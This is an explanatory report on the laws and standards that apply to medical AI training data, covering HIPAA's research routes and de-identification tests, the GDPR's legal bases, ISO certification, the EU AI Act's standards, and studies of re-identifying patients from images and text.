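# Laws and standards for medical AI data, from HIPAA and ISO 27001 to good manufacturing practice

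## Why one medical dataset falls under many sets of rules

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from health data and uses them to detect disease, predict outcomes, guide treatment or check the manufacture of medicines. The data might be breast X-rays paired with biopsy results, or microscope images of cells on a production line. The dataset team consists of the people in hospitals, universities, software firms and drug companies who obtain these examples, remove patients' names, attach the right answers, and keep the collection secure and current.

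A dataset team is subject to several regimes at once, where a regime is a set of rules and whoever checks or enforces them. The most familiar is privacy law, which includes the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union. Customers often expect certification to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Drug makers work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required rules for making medicines consistently and recording how they were made. Device makers run a quality management system, and the EU now also has an AI Act. Different people wrote these rules at different times for different purposes, and few of them were thinking about training data.

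### What a dataset team does

*Technical specification of a framework for the collection of clinical images* (Mackenzie, Halling-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives a good picture of the work. The group, based at an English hospital trust and a Dutch screening centre, draws on its experience with a large database of British mammograms.

Collection starts inside the hospital. A dedicated server searches the clinical database for cases that fit the team's criteria, such as every cancer and a selection of normal scans. It then pulls the matching images from the hospital's picture archive, usually overnight to avoid slowing the network. Before the images leave the hospital, software on the same server replaces the patients' identifiers with codes and stores the key to those codes in encrypted form.

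Labelling takes longer, because an image is of little use without its "ground truth", the definitive medical outcome, and a biopsy result may arrive weeks after the scan. The server therefore has to check the clinical records repeatedly, over years if possible. Early diagnoses that turned out wrong are especially valuable, but only if the team corrects them, because an AI system trained on uncorrected ones will learn the mistakes. Where the records lack detail, experienced readers mark the position and size of each lesion by hand.

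The team then cleans the data. The same person may appear twice, a scan may carry the wrong patient's results, or a radiation dose report may be stored as an image. Technicians' initials are sometimes burned into the image. The team sets aside part of the clean data for testing, and must keep each patient's images from appearing in both the training and test sets, which would make the results look better than they are.

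After that the team stores, backs up and shares the data, often for as long as the project lasts. Under the British approach, a data access committee reviews each outside request, and successful applicants sign a licence. Patients can opt out. At every collection run the software compares new cases with the opt-out list, and if the database already holds someone on the list, it deletes that person's images and the entry linking them to their code. Deleting data from the central database does not by itself affect copies that licensees already hold or models already trained on the data. Contracts have to deal with the copies, but the models are harder to deal with.

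### From identified to anonymous data

A medical image is identified data when it arrives, because its header contains the patient's name, hospital number and date of birth along with the scanner settings. The team pseudonymises it by replacing the identifiers with a code that somebody can still trace back to the patient. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest replacing the name with a running number and changing the date of birth to 1 January of the same year, which preserves the patient's approximate age. Fields that scanner manufacturers define themselves need special care, because the same field may hold useful technical information on one machine and personal details on another.

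Anonymous data is data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. WIPO's *Health data governance and standards*, a survey by the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, while pseudonymised data remains personal data when held by someone who can trace it to a person. HIPAA has its own category, de-identified data, with two tests, and a file can pass one law's threshold without passing the other's.

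If a team anonymised everything on the first day, it could no longer add next year's biopsy result to the right patient or find the records of someone who opts out. The British database avoids this problem by coding the data twice. The hospital applies one code, and the central team replaces it with an unrelated one before releasing anything. A researcher who receives the images has neither key, and Mackenzie and colleagues call the result "anonymised in context". By this reasoning, the same image is personal data in the hospital and anonymous on the researcher's computer. Mackenzie and colleagues base this view on the UK regulator's guidance, so a team in another country would have to make the argument under its own law.

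### The kinds of rule and their force

Statutes and regulations bind everyone in their scope. Legislatures pass the laws, sometimes leaving an agency to write the details, and public authorities enforce them. The Office for Civil Rights in the US health department enforces HIPAA, national data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces US rules on medicines and devices. Depending on the law, anyone who doesn't comply can be fined, ordered to stop using the data, or kept from selling a product.

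Regulators also publish guidance on how they interpret the law. Nobody can fine a team just for departing from this guidance, but investigators tend to start from it, and a team that departs from it has to show that its approach satisfies the law. The law sometimes requires regulators to publish guidance. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the European Commission to explain by 1 August 2027 how companies can combine the Act's duties with existing product law.

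International standards come from private bodies. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a US government primer, quotes the usual definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, and ISO/IEC 27001, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO does not check whether companies meet these standards, so companies that want a certificate have to hire an external certification body, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains. A company that fails is not fined, but it gets no certificate or loses the one it had, and it may lose customers who wanted the certificate.

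Industry practice is even less binding. The technical standard for medical images, DICOM, has a supplement on which header fields to remove, and Mackenzie and colleagues recommend it as a reference, but the body that publishes it doesn't inspect whether teams follow it. Industry practice matters most after a leak, when a regulator or court compares what the team did with what careful teams ordinarily do.

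A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and their lawyers write it. The agreements behind an imaging database settle who owns the data, who pays if something goes wrong, and how the arrangement ends. Each party checks that the other complies, and can terminate the contract or sue if it doesn't. Some contracts are required by law. HIPAA, for example, obliges a hospital to sign a particular kind of agreement with any contractor that handles patient information for it.

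Last, an organisation can make rules for itself, through a written policy or an internal ethics board that can refuse lawful projects. Its managers enforce these rules, and the usual penalty is a stopped project or a disciplinary hearing. A company that advertises its policy takes on more legal risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise about privacy as a deceptive practice.

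### Audit, inspection and certification

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the standard vocabulary, defines audit, inspection, certification and accreditation. Conformity assessment is the general term for any demonstration that something meets stated requirements. In an audit, someone gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to see how far the requirements are met. In an inspection, someone examines the thing itself and judges it against detailed requirements or by professional judgement. Certification is an independent body's written statement that the requirements are met, while a company's statement about itself is called a declaration. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certification body is competent and impartial.

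Who checks a control matters as much as how they check it. A control is a specific safeguard that an auditor can check, such as a quarterly review of who can open a dataset. The team's own compliance officer, a hospital that buys the team's product, and a certification body may each examine the review log. These are first-, second- and third-party assessments, respectively. An internal audit by an outside consultant is still a first-party assessment, not an independent one, because the consultant works under the company's direction.

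Regulators use "inspection" more narrowly, to mean an official visit backed by legal powers. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a set of answers for device makers, contrasts these inspections with third-party audits. FDA inspectors check compliance with the law and schedule visits according to risk, while third-party auditors check conformity with a standard every year on a three-year plan. A certificate is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, but it does not exempt a company from inspection. According to ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

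### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard compulsory is by contract. A hospital that will share scans only with holders of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate makes the standard compulsory for any company that needs those scans. A public purchaser can do the same on a larger scale by requiring the certificate from bidders, so that only certified companies can compete for a whole health system's business. The standard remains voluntary for companies without such customers.

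A government can also write a standard into law. The FDA did so with ISO 13485, whose 2016 edition became part of the American device quality regulation on 2 February 2026. Device makers must now follow it, though the FDA neither requires nor issues certificates. If ISO revises the standard, the 2016 edition will stay in the regulation unless the FDA amends it. Inspectors may now also read a company's internal quality audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old regulation shielded from them. If a device maker has audited the contractor that labels its images, an inspector can ask for the report.

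In the EU's gentler method, the Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that translates a law into technical detail. It reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the "presumption of conformity". Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe this as shifting the burden of proof without changing the duty to comply. A company may still comply another way, but it then has to prove that it meets the requirements, which is a strong reason to follow the standard.

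The Commission has cited only one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which affects dataset teams because it requires a provider's quality system to cover how data is acquired, labelled, stored and retained. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, does not have the same legal status under the Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found it not fully aligned with the Act.

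The remaining standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The delay helped persuade legislators to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work. The concern seems fair to me in principle, because private committees are writing text that most companies will treat as the law.

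### What each regime attaches to

Several sets of rules can apply to one medical dataset because each covers something different. The GDPR covers information about an identifiable person, so it still applies when the file passes to another company. HIPAA binds health providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors, so it may not cover the same record when someone else holds it. Device law and the AI Act cover the product that a company builds from the data, and GMP covers the manufacturing process and its records. Other rules apply when data crosses a border. According to WIPO, a company that sends personal data out of China needs a security assessment by the state internet regulator, an accredited certification or a set of standard contract terms.

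Suppose a hospital in Ohio takes immune cells from a leukaemia patient and ships them to a company's plant in the Netherlands, which engineers them into a treatment for that patient alone and photographs them at each step. The hospital keeps a copy of one photograph in the patient's chart, and HIPAA covers that copy. The plant handles personal data in the EU, so the GDPR applies there, even though the patient is American. If the plant relies on the photograph to decide whether the treatment is fit to release, GMP governs it as a manufacturing record. The company then trains software on thousands of such photographs to predict which patients will respond, and sells the software to doctors. Device regulators in the US and the EU then have an interest in where the photographs came from and who labelled them. Sending the photographs to the company's engineers in Boston exports personal data from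 the EU. The hospital's contract may also allow the company to use the photograph only for treating the patient.

The main regimes stood as follows in December 2026.

| Regime | Attaches to | Who checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US) | Health providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors | Office for Civil Rights | Binding |
| GDPR (EU) | Data about identifiable people | National data protection authorities | Binding |
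| China's data export rules | Personal and "important" data leaving China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding |
| GMP for medicines | Manufacturing process and records | FDA; European national inspectors | Binding |
| US device quality regulation, including ISO 13485 | Device maker's quality system | FDA | Binding |
| EU medical device law | The device | National authorities and the assessors they designate | Binding |
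| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The AI product | National authorities and the assessors they designate | Enacted; binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EN 18286 | AI provider's quality system | The provider or an outside assessor | Voluntary, with presumption of conformity |
| Other AI Act standards | Risk management, cybersecurity, logging and more | Nobody yet | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Organisation's information security | Certification bodies | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
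| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's management of AI | Certification bodies | Voluntary |
| Research ethics review | Research on people | Ethics committee or institutional review board | Binding where the law covers the research |
| Customer contract | The parties who sign | The other party | Binding on the parties |
| Internal ethics board | The organisation's own projects | The board | Voluntary |

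## How HIPAA lets patient records become training data

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, mainly to help workers keep their health insurance between jobs and to standardise electronic billing. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued the law's Privacy Rule in 2000. The rule governs how patient information may be used and shared but has no provision on training AI, so a team that wants to train a model on hospital records has to fit the project into categories that HHS drew up for treatment, billing and medical research.

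### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA binds insurers, clearinghouses and providers, which it calls "covered entities". Clearinghouses convert billing data between formats, and providers count only if they bill electronically. The definition includes nearly every American hospital, but not a therapist who accepts only cash, a company that sells fitness trackers, or a drug maker running a trial. HIPAA protects the identifiable health information that covered entities and their contractors hold, known as protected health information (PHI). A scan with a hospital number in its header is PHI even if the patient's name has been removed.

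A contractor that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf is a business associate, whatever any contract says. If a hospital sends scans to a labelling firm without signing the required agreement, the firm is still a business associate and the hospital has broken the rule.

Suppose a hospital hires an AI developer to clean its head scans and build a model that flags bleeding for the hospital's own radiologists. The developer is a business associate. It may use the scans only as the agreement allows and, with small exceptions, only in ways that would be lawful for the hospital itself. It can't simply keep them to improve a product it sells to other hospitals. Many agreements therefore include a clause, perhaps the most valuable one for the developer, that lets it de-identify the scans and keep the result.

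If the hospital gives the same scans to the same developer for the developer's own research study, the developer isn't working for the hospital, so it isn't a business associate. HIPAA controls whether the hospital may send the scans, and the developer's duties come from whatever it signed to get them. HIPAA doesn't apply to a developer that buys de-identified scans from a broker or collects photographs of moles directly from an app's users.

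### Hospital operations and research

By default, a hospital needs a patient's signed authorisation before it discloses PHI. *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus* (Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider, 2025), a summary of HHS answers from that August, lists treatment as one of several exceptions. Payment and health care operations are also exceptions, and health care operations matters most for a hospital that wants to build its own model.

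Health care operations include quality improvement, staff training, business planning and similar internal work. HHS says the primary purpose of any resulting study must not be to produce generalisable knowledge. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Because the definitions depend on purpose, one project can count as operations and another as research even if they use the same code and data.

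A hospital that trains a sepsis alarm on its own records to reduce deaths on its own wards is carrying out health care operations. It needs no authorisation or research waiver, but the team must limit itself to the minimum information necessary. If the hospital designs the project to find out whether such alarms work in hospitals generally, it is doing research and must use one of the research routes. Publishing the results of a genuine quality improvement project doesn't turn the earlier work into research, but the hospital needs research permission before it goes back to the records to answer the wider question.

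Commercial development fits neither category well. A company building a product for sale isn't running the hospital, and it may not intend to add to public knowledge. Some ethics boards will accept product development as research, because HHS's definition of research includes development and testing. If a board refuses, the company's remaining options are patient authorisations or de-identified data.

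HIPAA also bars a hospital from taking payment for PHI unless the patients' authorisations disclose the payment, though a researcher may cover the reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data. HIPAA sets no such limit on de-identified data, which is a large part of why hospitals license data in that form.

### Permission from patients or from a board

An authorisation gives the team the richest data because the patient can agree to the use of everything in the chart. The form must describe the information, name who will release it and who will receive it, and state the purpose and when the permission ends. It must also warn the patient that the recipient may pass the information on outside HIPAA's protection. Since 2013, HHS has let a form cover future research if the description is clear enough for a reasonable person to expect that research.

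Asking each patient for authorization works for a study that recruits patients as they come through the clinic, but it hardly works for 200,000 old scans. Many of the patients have moved or died, and those who reply will differ from those who don't, so the model learns from a skewed sample. Patients can also revoke their authorization. The team must then stop collecting their data, but it may keep using what it already has as far as the integrity of the study requires. The Privacy Rule has no provision on whether this exception covers a trained model.

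For old records, researchers usually ask for a waiver of authorisation instead. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people, can grant one, as can a privacy board set up for that purpose. The board must find that the project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, based on a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and a written assurance that nobody will reuse the data for something else. It must also find that the team could not practicably do the research without the waiver, or without identifiable records.

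A waiver covers only the study the board reviewed. If the team later wants to train a different model on the same records, it has to go back to the board. If a patient asks, the hospital must also be able to tell her which outside studies may have received her record under a waiver in the past six years. Few dataset teams think about this when they send the files, and the list is hard to reconstruct later.

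### Limited data sets

A limited data set is PHI without the direct identifiers, such as names, street addresses, telephone numbers, hospital numbers and full-face photographs. It can keep exact dates, ages, towns and full ZIP codes (US postcodes). Exact dates may be essential for a model that predicts how a disease progresses over days.

A hospital can share a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations without patient authorisation or a waiver. The recipient has to sign a data use agreement that states how it may use the data, requires safeguards, and bars it from identifying or contacting the patients. The hospital's copy is still PHI, so a leak of it can trigger HIPAA's duty to notify patients.

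A lawsuit against the University of Chicago's medical centre shows how much patients depend on the agreement for protection. The centre gave Google several years of records for research on predicting medical events. It had removed the names but left in the dates of service and the doctors' free-text notes, and the agreement barred Google from identifying anyone. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by matching the dates against the location data it holds on smartphone users. In July 2023 a federal appeals court threw the case out. He hadn't shown that Google had identified him or tried to, so he hadn't shown any harm that a court could remedy. He had sued under state law because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. The Office for Civil Rights usually starts an investigation from a complaint or a reported breach.

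### The Safe Harbor test

The Privacy Rule does not cover de-identified data, so a hospital may sell it, publish it, or let a developer keep it forever. Safe Harbor, one of the rule's two methods for de-identifying data, is a checklist.

The team must remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient or of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They are names; places smaller than a state; dates more precise than a year; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; social security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; licence and certificate numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints; full-face photographs and similar images; and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

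Two of these identifiers have exceptions. The team may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the areas that share those digits have more than 20,000 people in total. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. In its 2012 guidance, HHS listed 17 prefixes that fell short of that threshold in the 2000 census and told teams to check current figures. Ages up to 89 can stay, but the team must merge all higher ages into a single group, "90 or older", and remove any date that would reveal such an age.

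Take an invented patient, a woman with a broken hip.

| Field | Hospital chart | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Margaret Ellison | Removed |
| Date of birth | 4 March 1935 | Removed, including the year |
| Age | 91 | 90 or older |
| Home | Walpole, New Hampshire 03608 | New Hampshire, 000 |
| Admitted | 12 October 2026 | 2026 |
| Discharged | 19 October 2026 | 2026, after 7 days |
| Hospital number | 448-20913 | Removed, or replaced by a random code |
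| Implant | Model and serial number | Model only |
| Diagnosis | Fractured left hip | Unchanged |
| Nurse's note | Retired fire chief, first woman in the post. Daughter Ruth drove her in. | Daughter drove her in. |

The hospital must remove her year of birth because it shows that she is over 89. Her ZIP code becomes 000 because its prefix, 036, was on HHS's list. The length of her stay can remain because a duration isn't a date. If the hospital wants to add next year's X-ray to the same record, it may assign a code and keep the key, as long as the code isn't derived from information about her and the hospital doesn't share the key. Under the GDPR, a record coded this way is only pseudonymised.

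Mrs Ellison's old job could still identify her. Safe Harbor's list doesn't include occupation by name, but the rule also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Anyone who searches for the first woman to lead Walpole's fire department will find her, and a hospital in the area would know it.

HHS reads this condition narrowly. In its 2012 guidance, it explains that a hospital doesn't have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies showing that researchers can re-identify data of this type, so the hospital can still use the checklist.

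The Safe Harbor checklist works quite well for tables of ordinary records. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated the share of each state's population that would be unique on the remaining demographic details. It was between 0.01% and 0.25% under Safe Harbor, and between 10% and 60% for limited data sets. Kwok and Lafky (2011), in *Harder Than You Think*, tried to re-identify people in about 15,000 Safe Harbor records by matching the records with commercial marketing data, and correctly identified two. Both studies predate today's data brokers and AI tools, so the risk may be higher now, and neither study covered images.

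### Expert determination

In the other method, a person with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents how they reached that conclusion. The expert has to consider whether the expected recipient could identify patients from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit for the risk and doesn't require the expert to have a particular academic degree.

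Most experts start by sorting patients into groups that match on every detail an outsider could plausibly learn, such as sex, age and home area. If the outsider knows that a neighbour is in the dataset, and the neighbour's group has *k* members, the chance of picking the right record is 1/*k*. The highest risk in the dataset is one divided by the size of the smallest group. Guessing once for each patient in a group of *k* gives *k* × 1/*k* = 1 expected correct guess, so the average risk is the number of groups divided by the number of patients.

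| What the team keeps | Groups | Smallest group | Average risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, exact age, three-digit ZIP area | 600 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Sex, ten-year age band, three-digit ZIP area | 96 | 4 | 8% | 25% |
| Sex, ten-year age band, state | 32 | 12 | 2.7% | 8.3% |

Many experts use a limit of about 9%, or one in 11, which matches Medicare's practice of not publishing counts below 11. Only the coarsest version meets that limit, and it does so narrowly.

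The calculation assumes that the outsider knows the neighbour is in the dataset. Someone who starts from a record without knowing whose it is must search the whole population. If 3,000 people in the state share the smallest group's sex and age band, the chance of naming the right one is one in 3,000. An expert may also multiply the risk by the chance that anybody tries to identify a patient. With a strict contract and a locked computing environment, the expert might put that chance at 10%, which would reduce 8.3% to 0.83%.

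That last factor is the least certain, since nobody has good figures on how often recipients try to re-identify patients. It can also determine whether a file passes, so the same file may count as de-identified when a hospital sends it to one careful laboratory but not when the hospital posts it online. Experts often put an expiry date on their findings because the outside information an attacker could use keeps growing.

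Group counting doesn't protect patients when everyone in a group has the same diagnosis. If all 12 patients have HIV, the neighbour learns a patient's diagnosis without identifying that patient's record. A good expert checks for this separately.

Expert determination costs more than the Safe Harbor checklist, but it can preserve details that Safe Harbor would remove, including exact dates. Teams that need those details and want to avoid a data use agreement have little choice but to use expert determination.

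### Where images and free text cause trouble

HHS designed both tests with tables in mind, where a team can remove an identifier by deleting its column. But ultrasound machines, some older scanners and screen-capture software often write the patient's name into the medical image itself, so the name stays visible even after the team deletes it from the file's header. Text recognition software can find most of this text, but people still need to check for the rest.

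A detailed MRI of the brain also captures the skin, and free software can rebuild the face from it. Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers who had had brain scans and gave the photographs and rebuilt faces to a commercial face recognition service. It picked the right scan first for 70 of them, or 83%. In a 2021 study with 157 volunteers, the same group's matching rate was 97% with untreated scans, and still 28% to 38% after popular software had removed the faces. The Safe Harbor list includes full-face photographs and "comparable images". I think a scan that software can turn into a face belongs there too, but a team could argue that a stack of brain slices doesn't look like a photograph.

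Chest X-rays are a harder case because people can't normally recognise someone from them. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, tested whether a machine could. They used a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, with 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They trained a neural network to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person, and it was right for 95.55% of new pairs. When the network was given one X-ray and had to find others of the same person, its top choice was correct in 99.6% of cases. It also recognised people whose scans were ten or more years apart. On collections from other sources, its top choice was correct in at most 94% of cases.

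The network linked X-rays to one another but didn't produce names, so an attacker would first need an X-ray with a name on it, perhaps from a leak or an employer's medical file. The attacker could then find the patient's other images in the public collection and read the diagnoses attached to them. Fewer people can do this than can look up a ZIP code. But a dataset remains public once it is released, and the number of leaked medical images is unlikely to fall.

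In 2023 Packhäuser's group described a method that slightly warps each X-ray to hide the identifying patterns. When they retrained a matching network to attack the warped images, its score fell from 81.8% to 57.7%, where 50% is guessing. A stronger attacker might do better. Software that detects disease lost little accuracy on the warped images. For now it is easier to protect chest X-rays by controlling who receives them than by altering them.

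Free text is hard to de-identify because an identifier can appear anywhere in a sentence. MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, contains 331,794 discharge summaries for 145,915 patients, according to *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which used it to test language models. If every summary originally held ten identifiers and software caught 99% of them, about 33,000 would remain. Safe Harbor makes no allowance for a 1% error rate. Because the software looks for names and numbers, it will also miss a sentence about a man who survived last month's ferry accident. For large text collections, an expert's finding combined with controlled access is easier to defend than a claim to have removed every identifier. MIMIC-IV's managers release the notes only to approved researchers who sign an agreement.

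### The amendments of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule that it had first proposed in January 2021. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office. Compliance is due by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). Hospitals have until 18 January 2028 at the latest to update existing contracts with business associates, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*.

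The amendments mostly concern patients who want their own records. A hospital will have 15 days to respond to a request instead of 30, with one possible extension, and it can't charge for records that a patient downloads through a portal or an app. Hospitals and insurers may also share PHI with social services and community organisations, without the patient's authorisation, to coordinate that individual's care.

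None of these changes creates a new way for patient records to become training data. GAO describes HHS's aims as easier access and better-coordinated care, and neither research nor AI is among them. The research routes and both de-identification tests are unchanged. An insurer couldn't use the new care coordination permission to send records to a model builder, because that permission covers only the care of individuals.

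The amendments will affect dataset teams indirectly. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the new definition of an electronic health record includes imaging and laboratory data. A model developer that also runs a hospital's image archive as a business associate will have to retrieve a patient's images quickly enough for the hospital to meet the 15-day limit. Patients' access requests don't cover a separate de-identified training copy.

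In January 2025, HHS proposed changes to the Security Rule, which sets HIPAA's safeguards for electronic PHI. The proposal covers patient data in AI training sets, according to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026). It remains a draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) gives July 2027 as the target date for a final version.

The amendments may matter most for data that leaves HIPAA's protection. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that HHS now distinguishes an app that works for the patient from a product that works for a hospital. When a patient sends her chart to her own app, the company behind the app is not a business associate, and HIPAA doesn't cover its copy. A company could assemble a large training set this way without any hospital's agreement.

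### Health data outside HIPAA

State law covers some of what HIPAA leaves out. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which applied to most companies from 31 March 2024, protects any personal information that reveals a consumer's health, including conditions that a company infers from shopping data, for example. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than the requested service requires. Training a general model would rarely be necessary, so an app developer would probably need separate consent. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation. Consumers can demand deletion, and the company must pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with. Consumers can also sue. The Act exempts PHI and patient data that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard.

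Nevada has a similar law, but it doesn't give people the right to sue. Texas applies its medical privacy law to almost anyone who possesses PHI, so a developer that is only a recipient under HIPAA can have direct duties there. Texas also prohibits re-identifying patients without their consent. If either party lives or does business in California, a contract to sell or license de-identified patient data must forbid re-identification. HIPAA overrides only state laws that are less protective, so a hospital must also follow the stricter ones.

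Washington State's legislators acted partly out of concern for abortion patients after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022. HHS tried to strengthen federal protection for reproductive health records in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down most of that rule on 18 June 2025, according to HHS's *Regulatory Initiatives*. Most efforts to protect these records now come from the states.

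The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies nationwide for breaking privacy promises. In February 2023 GoodRx, a prescription discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google despite promising not to. The FTC also cited its rule requiring health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about unauthorised disclosures.

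The 2022 settlement with Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, is more alarming for a dataset team. The FTC accused the company of collecting children's data without proper parental consent. Kurbo and its parent company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data, along with any models or algorithms they had built from it. A company can budget for a fine, but it may lose its product if it has to delete the model the product depends on.

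### Why no model is "HIPAA compliant"

HIPAA regulates what covered entities and business associates do. It doesn't regulate AI models themselves, and HHS doesn't certify software, though vendors advertise models as HIPAA compliant. Using the same model can be lawful in one hospital and unlawful in another, depending on the contract, the purpose and who can see the data.

A doctor who pastes a patient's chart into a consumer chatbot discloses PHI to a company that hasn't signed a business associate agreement. CCSB's warning that public tools such as ChatGPT don't comply with HIPAA is less exact, because the same underlying model may be fine if the hospital signs an agreement and uses a suitable version of the service. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers discloses nothing to the model's maker, but it still needs a lawful purpose for using the records.

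Kweon and colleagues report that they ran OpenAI's GPT models on "Azure's HIPAA-compliant platform", Microsoft's cloud service, and ran the 24 open models on their own machines. This was a sensible precaution, which they took to follow the usage terms of MIMIC-IV, which restrict where users may send the notes. HIPAA wasn't the reason, since the discharge summaries had already been de-identified.

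Language models can memorise parts of their training text, including identifiable patient records. If someone can get a model to reproduce a patient's name and diagnosis, there is a good argument that the model contains PHI and that the hospital would be disclosing PHI by sharing it. A developer who trains on identifiable records under a waiver and wants to release the model should first test it for memorised text and make sure that the board's approval covers the release.

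## European data protection law and limits on sending health data abroad

The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018. A company that obtains identifiable hospital scans for its own product has full duties under the GDPR, even though it might have none under HIPAA.

The GDPR divides these duties between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A hospital that trains its own model is a controller, and the firm it hires to outline tumours on its scans is a processor, much like a business associate under HIPAA. National data protection authorities can fine either one up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. The authorities can also order either one to stop using the data.

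### Two legal grounds for each use

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and a team needs at least one. Three suit model training: consent, a public-interest task laid down in law, and legitimate interests. A controller that relies on legitimate interests has to name a real and lawful interest, show that it needs personal data to pursue that interest, and show that the patients' interests don't outweigh it.

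Health data needs a further legal ground, because Article 9 prohibits its use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, public health, and research that EU or national law permits. A start-up may therefore have a legitimate interest in detecting strokes earlier but no right to train a model on patients' scans. The medical care exception covers a radiologist who reads a scan, but it is unlikely to cover using that scan to develop a product for sale to other hospitals.

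The research exception varies between countries because national legislatures write much of it. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse their own treatment records for research without asking patients, but generally bars them from passing those records to outsiders. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) in April. According to the draft, a team with no suitable law to rely on can ask patients for explicit consent. The consent may cover a whole area of research, such as breast imaging, if the team follows ethical standards and adds safeguards to make up for the vagueness. The team can also ask patients again for each new project.

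### When training counts as research

Purpose limitation bars a team from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. According to an EDPB factsheet (2026), reuse for research is presumed compatible with the original purpose, though the team still needs a legal basis and safeguards.

The EDPB's draft lists six factors for deciding whether a project counts as research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to advance science or apply it in a new way. A project with all six is presumed to be research. If some are missing, the controller has to justify calling it research.

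A project with a commercial aim can still count as research. The EDPB's examples of research include a drug company's clinical trial and an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university and publishes the results. A retailer that analyses its customers for marketing does not qualify. A company that tunes its fracture detector on customers' scans and publishes nothing falls somewhere in between, probably closer to the retailer. Data labelling counts as research if it is done for a research project.

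### Limits on what a team collects and keeps

Data minimisation limits a team to the data its purpose requires, which is hard to apply if the team hasn't settled the purpose. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB tells authorities to expect some detail from developers early on, such as the type of model, what it should do, and whether they mean to sell it. A team building a lung nodule detector can justify collecting a patient's scan, biopsy result and smoking history, but not marital status. Minimisation can also allow a team to use more data, since the EDPB accepts the use of personal data to find bias if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't do the job.

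Under the storage limitation principle, the team must delete or anonymise personal data once it has served its purpose. The team can keep research data longer, for example if the first results lead to new projects. A patient's right to erasure does not apply if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

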